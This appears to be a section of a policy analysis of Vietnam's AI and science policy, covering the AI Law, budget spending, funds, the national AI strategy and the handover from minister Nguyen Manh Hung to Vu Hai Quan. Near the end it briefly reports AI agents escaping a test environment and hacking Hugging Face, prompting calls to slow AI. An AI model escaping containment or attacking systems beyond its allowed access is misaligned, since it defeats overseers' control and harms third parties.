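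He had already suggested to VietNamNet that large firms master AI and rent it to smaller companies for 500,000 dong a month. If the state had paid for some of the work, the large firm would have to open part of the results to others. The price is plausible before running costs are counted. About 3,300 subscribers, a small fraction of the country's digital technology firms, would cover his development cost of 100 billion dong in five years. But that sum is only about $3.8 million, a small budget for a leading AI developer, so the plan makes most sense for adapting open models.

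Hung also wanted the state to create demand, since without a domestic market Vietnamese AI companies would "remain small forever". He said the National Technology Innovation Fund would spend at least 30–40 percent of its money on AI applications, including vouchers for small and medium-sized companies to buy Vietnamese AI. VGP's report of the speech gave the figure as "at least 40 percent". The merger was more obviously useful here, because one minister could now both direct the fund, which belonged to the science side of the ministry, and promote the industry. Many of the likely sellers were digital firms that the information ministry had overseen.

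### Where he relied on Resolution 57

Hung used Resolution 57 most directly in February 2025, when he told the industry gathering that the National Assembly had to act first because the resolution identified regulation as the main obstacle and called for institutions to become a competitive advantage. Công Thương likewise wrote that Resolution 193 was meant to turn Resolution 57 promptly into law. In his earlier VietNamNet interview, Hung also cited the Politburo's preference for buying Vietnamese products as a reason to expect more public contracts for small technology firms.

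Hung relied less on Resolution 57 when he turned to AI. Neither the September speech nor the December essay mentions it. Both refer to the goals of the Party and state, and to the prime minister's list of strategic technologies, which includes AI. VietnamPlus presented the AI Law as a way of carrying out the resolution, but in its own words rather than Hung's. Perhaps he no longer needed to cite the resolution, because by then the government had ordered the law and few people opposed it.

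### Risks and the fear of falling behind

The specific risks Hung named were to ethics, employment and social trust. He also said that AI's power may exceed that of nuclear energy, and so its problems "may be greater than the atomic bomb". He was speaking at a conference on AI's "unlimited power and unforeseeable challenges", which may partly explain the dramatic comparison, but he kept it in the December essay.

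Hung described AI and its problems as twins, like yin and yang, which people cannot separate and must manage wisely. He did not conclude that Vietnam should slow down. He argued that AI would never mature without its problems and that it could solve many of them, for example by training workers and detecting breaches of AI ethics. Neither example comes close to dealing with a danger on the scale of the atomic bomb, and he did not explain what would happen if AI's problems grew faster than its ability to fix them.

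He worried more about Vietnam falling behind. He said every Asian "dragon" or "tiger" had become one by taking advantage of a new industrial revolution, while Vietnam had missed its chances because of war. Now that the country was at peace and had escaped poverty, he wanted it to concentrate "all resources" on AI. In February he had said that people, businesses and nations that use AI would outdo those that don't.

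His main safeguard was human control. Both texts end with the principle that AI should assist people, who make the final decisions and keep the responsibility. Part of this principle reached the law, which prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the means by which humans supervise and control AI systems. His six principles for the law and the strategy were risk-based management, transparency and accountability, putting people at the centre, self-reliance, growth, and digital sovereignty.

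The nuclear comparison had less influence on the law. Someone who took it literally would probably want the strictest rules for the most powerful models, whatever their use. The September draft had a version of such rules, requiring adversarial testing for models that posed systemic risks, but by December Hung was describing the law's lack of model regulation as an advantage.

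## What came of these policies, and what lasted after Hung left office?

On 8 April 2026 the National Assembly approved Vu Hai Quan, Hung's deputy, as the new minister of science and technology. Phạm reports in *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister* that all 481 deputies who took part voted in favour, but they were voting on the whole list of ministers, so the result doesn't show what they thought of Quan. He has a doctorate in information technology, headed an AI laboratory at the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City for many years, and ran the national university there until September 2025. He then joined Hung's ministry as its standing deputy minister, three months before the AI Law passed.

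By then Hung was no longer on the Party's Central Committee. The Party had elected a new committee in January that included Quan, so Hung's departure was probably predictable some months ahead.

The two men held a handover ceremony on 9 April. Hoang (2026) described it in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*, an article for the ministry's own journal. Hung thanked the staff, asked them to forgive his shortcomings and told them to be "output-oriented" in everything they did. Quan called him a "captain" who had steered the ministry through the merger and the first phase of Resolution 57, and hoped he would keep giving strategic advice. Praise is customary on these occasions, but Quan credited Hung with carrying out the merger and the resolution, not with designing them. Hoang's account mentions no new post for Hung.

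### Putting the AI Law into effect

The AI Law had been in force for less than six weeks when Hung left, so most of the work of applying it fell to Quan. The national AI ethics framework had already taken effect in March, the same month as the law, according to Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026).

The list of high-risk systems took longer. Báo Chính phủ, the government's online newspaper, reported on 2 July that Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung had signed it as Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg (*Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao*, 2026). The law was therefore in force for about four months without the list that determines which systems face its strictest rules.

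The standards for testing those systems are still incomplete. On 21 November the National Assembly told the responsible agencies to keep developing standards, testing methods and the capacity to assess high-risk AI "in 2027 and the following years", as reported in VnExpress' *Ít nhất 15% ngân sách chi sự nghiệp khoa học* (2026). The compliance deadlines for existing systems also fall in 2027, so some companies may have to comply before the state has finished deciding how to test their systems.

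On 28 August the ministry opened a national database of AI systems and a website where companies can submit declarations and complete procedures. Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) describes the website as a single point of contact for state management of AI. Nguyen Khac Lich, head of the ministry's digital technology and AI department, said the database would support monitoring and inspection, according to Việt Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026).

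The national AI development fund has fared worse. Hung had kept it in the final version of the law, but in June the business newspaper VnEconomy ran an article headlined *Không thành lập Quỹ trí tuệ nhân tạo quốc gia mới* ("No new national AI fund to be established"). It reported that Ho Quoc Dung had agreed to a proposal from Quan's ministry about the fund's draft decree (Hạ, 2026). A July survey of AI policy in the People's Army Newspaper still described the government as "considering" the fund, so the matter may not have been fully settled.

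In September the existing National Technology Innovation Fund invited applications for AI projects. It offered up to 3 billion dong (about $114,000) per project for up to 12 months, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Kêu gọi đề xuất nhiệm vụ đổi mới công nghệ* (2026). The most likely explanation is that Quan's ministry decided to use the old fund instead of creating a second one. If so, this is the clearest case of Quan dropping something that Hung had defended before the Assembly. The change may make little difference to firms that want to apply AI, because Hung had also planned to pay for such projects from the innovation fund. But $114,000 would cover little of the cost of developing a model.

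### The July review and the new committee

The Party reviewed the first 18 months of Resolution 57 at a national conference on 1 July 2026. To Lam chaired it, and more than 568,000 people attended, mostly by video link. Nguyen Hai Ninh, who runs the Party Central Committee's office, reported that 1,469 of the tasks assigned so far had deadlines. Officials had completed 84.8 percent of these, and 3.8 percent were overdue, according to VNA's *Politburo sets six priorities for implementing Resolution No. 57* (2026).

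But the same report acknowledged that officials had completed many tasks "administratively", without a working product or a measurable effect, and that the country still had few commercial products and few technologies it had mastered itself. The report named implementation as the biggest obstacle. VOV's *Resolution 57 drives Vietnam's shift towards an innovation-driven economy* (2026) paraphrases To Lam as telling the conference that success should be measured by tangible improvements, and no longer by the number of legal documents issued or procedures completed.

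Hung's ministry had been most successful at producing legal documents. It counted ten laws in its first year, and by November 2026 the total under both ministers was 11. (VNA put the number for the whole state at 30 laws. VOV's figure of six must cover only some of them.) To Lam's remark wasn't necessarily a criticism of Hung, since somebody had to write the laws first, but it meant the Party would judge Quan by a different standard.

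The Politburo also ordered a 100-day plan to address slow spending, fragmented data and the gap between finished paperwork and results. On 30 July, it reorganised the Central Steering Committee by Decision 208-QD/TW, expanding it from its original 19 members to 31. Prime Minister Le Minh Hung became its head, a position To Lam held when the committee was founded. The new standing deputy head is Luong Tam Quang, the minister of public security, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026). Nguyen Duy Ngoc, the head of the Party's Organisation Commission, was standing deputy head at the time of the July conference.

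Quan is a standing member, a step up from Hung's ordinary membership in 2025. But he ranks below the police minister, one of whose deputies is also a standing member. The Party seems to have moved leadership of the work closer to the government, and within the government it gave the Ministry of Public Security a stronger position than the ministry that drafts most of the policy. This continues a trend from the merger, when the police took over network security.

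To Lam has stayed involved, though. He signed the decision and chaired a meeting of the committee after its restructuring, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Drastic measures taken to turn Resolution 57 into action* (2026). At the meeting, he called the change a strategic shift. The committee was to move from monitoring implementation to managing outcomes, and to treat a task as complete only once people were using the results.

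### Results against the targets

Vietnam has met the Politburo's budget target, at least in planned spending. The state allocated about 95,000 billion dong ($3.6 billion), or 3 percent of its total spending, to science, technology, innovation and digital transformation in 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Turning $3.6b in science investment into real-world value* (2026). The figure was 75,000 billion dong in 2025, and Quan told the Assembly on 12 November that he expected 120,000 billion in 2027, according to VnExpress' *Bộ trưởng Khoa học và Công nghệ Vũ Hải Quân trả lời* (2026).

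The country's progress toward spending 2 percent of GDP on research and development is harder to measure, because these budgets include digital transformation and leave out private research. Mariam Sherman, the World Bank's division director for Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, wrote in Việt Nam News that research spending as a share of GDP would roughly double if the 100 largest state enterprises fully used the money they contribute for science and technology, which suggests how low the starting point is.

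On 21 November, the Assembly ordered that the 2027 budget meet the 15 percent floor for strategic technologies. By then the ministry had approved 19 projects worth 6,600 billion dong. Since 71.8 percent of that comes from outside the state, the public contribution is only about 1,860 billion dong, or $70 million.

The AI rankings look better. Quan reported that Vietnam had risen 18 places in the Global AI Index, to 40th of 93 countries. In a 2026 ranking of digital and AI competitiveness, it was 36th in the world and third in ASEAN. That ranking covers much more than AI research and development, the subject of Resolution 57's top-three goal. But the resolution named no index, so the government could argue that it has reached the goal four years early.

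VOV put the digital economy at 14.02 percent of GDP in 2025, less than half the goal of at least 30 percent by 2030. Nguyen and Nguyen gave a higher figure, 18.3 percent, for 2024. The two figures probably use different definitions, since VOV described the sector as growing strongly.

VOV reported that Vietnamese companies had developed around 65 percent of the core technologies in their AI surveillance cameras, and that the country had more than 4,200 graphics processors for AI research and applications. FPT is investing about $200 million with Nvidia in an "AI factory", according to the People's Army Newspaper. But in July, ten months after Hung had promised a national supercomputing centre, technology companies were still asking for shared computing resources and faster construction of AI infrastructure.

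### Why the money was slow to arrive

By 30 October 2026, state bodies had spent 42.12 percent of the year's money for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. The rates were lower for innovation (27.98 percent) and digital transformation (29.90 percent), according to Báo Chính phủ's *Bộ trưởng Bộ KH&CN* (2026). Hoang Minh Hieu, a deputy from Nghe An, told the Assembly that more than 18,000 billion dong had no detailed allocation and that agencies wanted to return or cancel another 8,000 billion, according to VnExpress' *Bộ trưởng Khoa học và Công nghệ* (2026). He asked why the ministry wanted a bigger budget for 2027 when it couldn't spend its 2026 budget.

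Quan gave several reasons for the delay. The budget had grown sevenfold, from about 12,000 billion dong a year, and the laws needed to spend it had only taken effect in late 2025 or 2026. Project proposals also now had to start from a practical problem, whereas they used to start from what scientists wanted to study. He added that other ministries and the provinces draw up the budgets, his ministry assesses them and the finance ministry allocates the money. He accepted that some of the delay could have arisen in his own ministry.

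The legal delay is a convincing reason, and it qualifies Hung's record for speed, since the money was slow to move even though the law passed quickly. The sevenfold increase is less convincing because the old figure covered only recurrent spending on science, while the new one includes investment and digital transformation. By the ministry's own figures, the combined budget grew by about 27 percent between 2025 and 2026.

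Quan's officials had identified another cause in August. The ministry's planning and finance department told Việt Nam News that people at some agencies and in some localities hesitated to use the new rules because they were afraid of making mistakes and reluctant to take responsibility. Many proposals were also vague about their goals or costs and had to go back for revision. Some bodies lacked the capacity to run large programmes. At the ministry's suggestion, the prime minister issued Directive 29, which ordered faster allocation and action on delayed projects.

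The liability rule in Resolution 193 was probably too weak to overcome this fear. It protected researchers only if they followed every procedure, which gave cautious people a reason to recheck the procedures before doing anything. The rule also did little for officials who worried about approving the wrong project. In November 2026, 21 months after Resolution 193, the Assembly was still calling for urgent guidance on lump-sum research contracts and telling agencies to put the principle of accepting risk into practice.

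Sherman had seen similar problems with an earlier target of spending 2 percent of the budget on science and technology. Actual spending was closer to 1 percent, and much of the money that state enterprises had to reserve for science and technology sat unused because the rules on spending it were too narrow. She recommended widening the permitted uses and awarding grants through competition and peer review instead of allocating them administratively. She also wanted the tax deduction for research rewritten so that smaller firms could claim it, and support concentrated on the firms most likely to create growth and good jobs. Her example was a programme in which the industry ministry and Samsung placed engineers in Vietnamese factories. The number of Vietnamese firms supplying Samsung rose from 25 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2023, and participants reported productivity gains of 30 to 50 percent.

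In its November resolution, the Assembly agreed with her about demanding results. Every strategic technology project must have a final product, a place to use it, dates for evaluation and some commercial potential. Agencies have to sign the contracts for eligible projects by the end of 2026. Ho Quoc Dung said the state was giving research money directly to companies for the first time, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Đổi mới triển khai nhiệm vụ khoa học, công nghệ* (2026). This funding is close to what Hung wanted from the merger, but without competitive selection the money could easily go to the firms with the best connections.

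### AI policy under Quan

Quan's ministry describes its main change as a move from making policy to implementing it. Bui Hoang Phuong, also a deputy minister under Hung, said in July that the question was no longer whether to pursue strategic technologies but how to deploy them (Việt Nam News, *MoST shifts focus from policymaking to implementation to drive growth*, 2026).

The ministry has nevertheless kept producing AI policy, some of it left over from Hung's time. On 28 August 2026, Prime Minister Le Minh Hung approved the new national AI strategy, which Nguyen Manh Hung had promised for the end of 2025. It keeps the goal of ranking in Southeast Asia's top three and adds the goal of ranking in Asia's top ten by 2045. Its targets for 2030 are for AI to account for around 6 percent of GDP and bring in $5 billion in exports, and for every public official to use AI weekly. Earlier in August,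 the government approved a national programme to train AI workers, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Phát triển nhân lực trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026).

The weekly target would be easy to meet without improving anyone's work, the sort of result To Lam had complained about in July. The Assembly has since been more cautious, deciding in November that public bodies may expand their use of AI only after checking its accuracy, legal basis, data security and usefulness, and that officials remain responsible for whatever they sign.

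Quan has also kept Hung's policy of self-reliance and made part of it binding. In June he issued criteria for AI platforms that assist public officials, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Chính thức có bộ tiêu chí đánh giá nền tảng AI* (2026). A nationwide pilot began in July. According to the People's Army Newspaper, a platform can join only if it uses a Vietnamese-language model controlled by a Vietnamese company and has its training and computing infrastructure in Vietnam. Tạ's *Phó Thủ tướng Hồ Quốc Dũng* (2026) reports that Ho Quoc Dung went further in November, calling for AI "Made in Vietnam" so that the country would not depend on platforms it could hardly control.

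This approach may leave officials with weaker tools than they could otherwise have had. Sherman argued that Vietnam's existing data-localisation rules already push companies towards slower, more expensive domestic servers and restrict their access to the foreign cloud platforms that offer the advanced AI tools. She was writing about businesses, and a government has better reasons than most companies to keep its data at home.

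The ministry's position on whether to slow AI down is much the same as Hung's. In September 2026 Việt Nam News asked it about calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for a slower pace, which followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The ministry's research institute for digital technology replied that one incident did not show that AI in general was out of human control. It pointed to the AI Law, under which people keep the power to intervene and legal liability "does not shift to the machine". This reply covers who is to blame when an AI system causes harm in Vietnam, but not what should happen if a developer loses control of a powerful model during testing. Vietnam could do little about a foreign laboratory's internal tests, but it is now encouraging its own companies to build large models.
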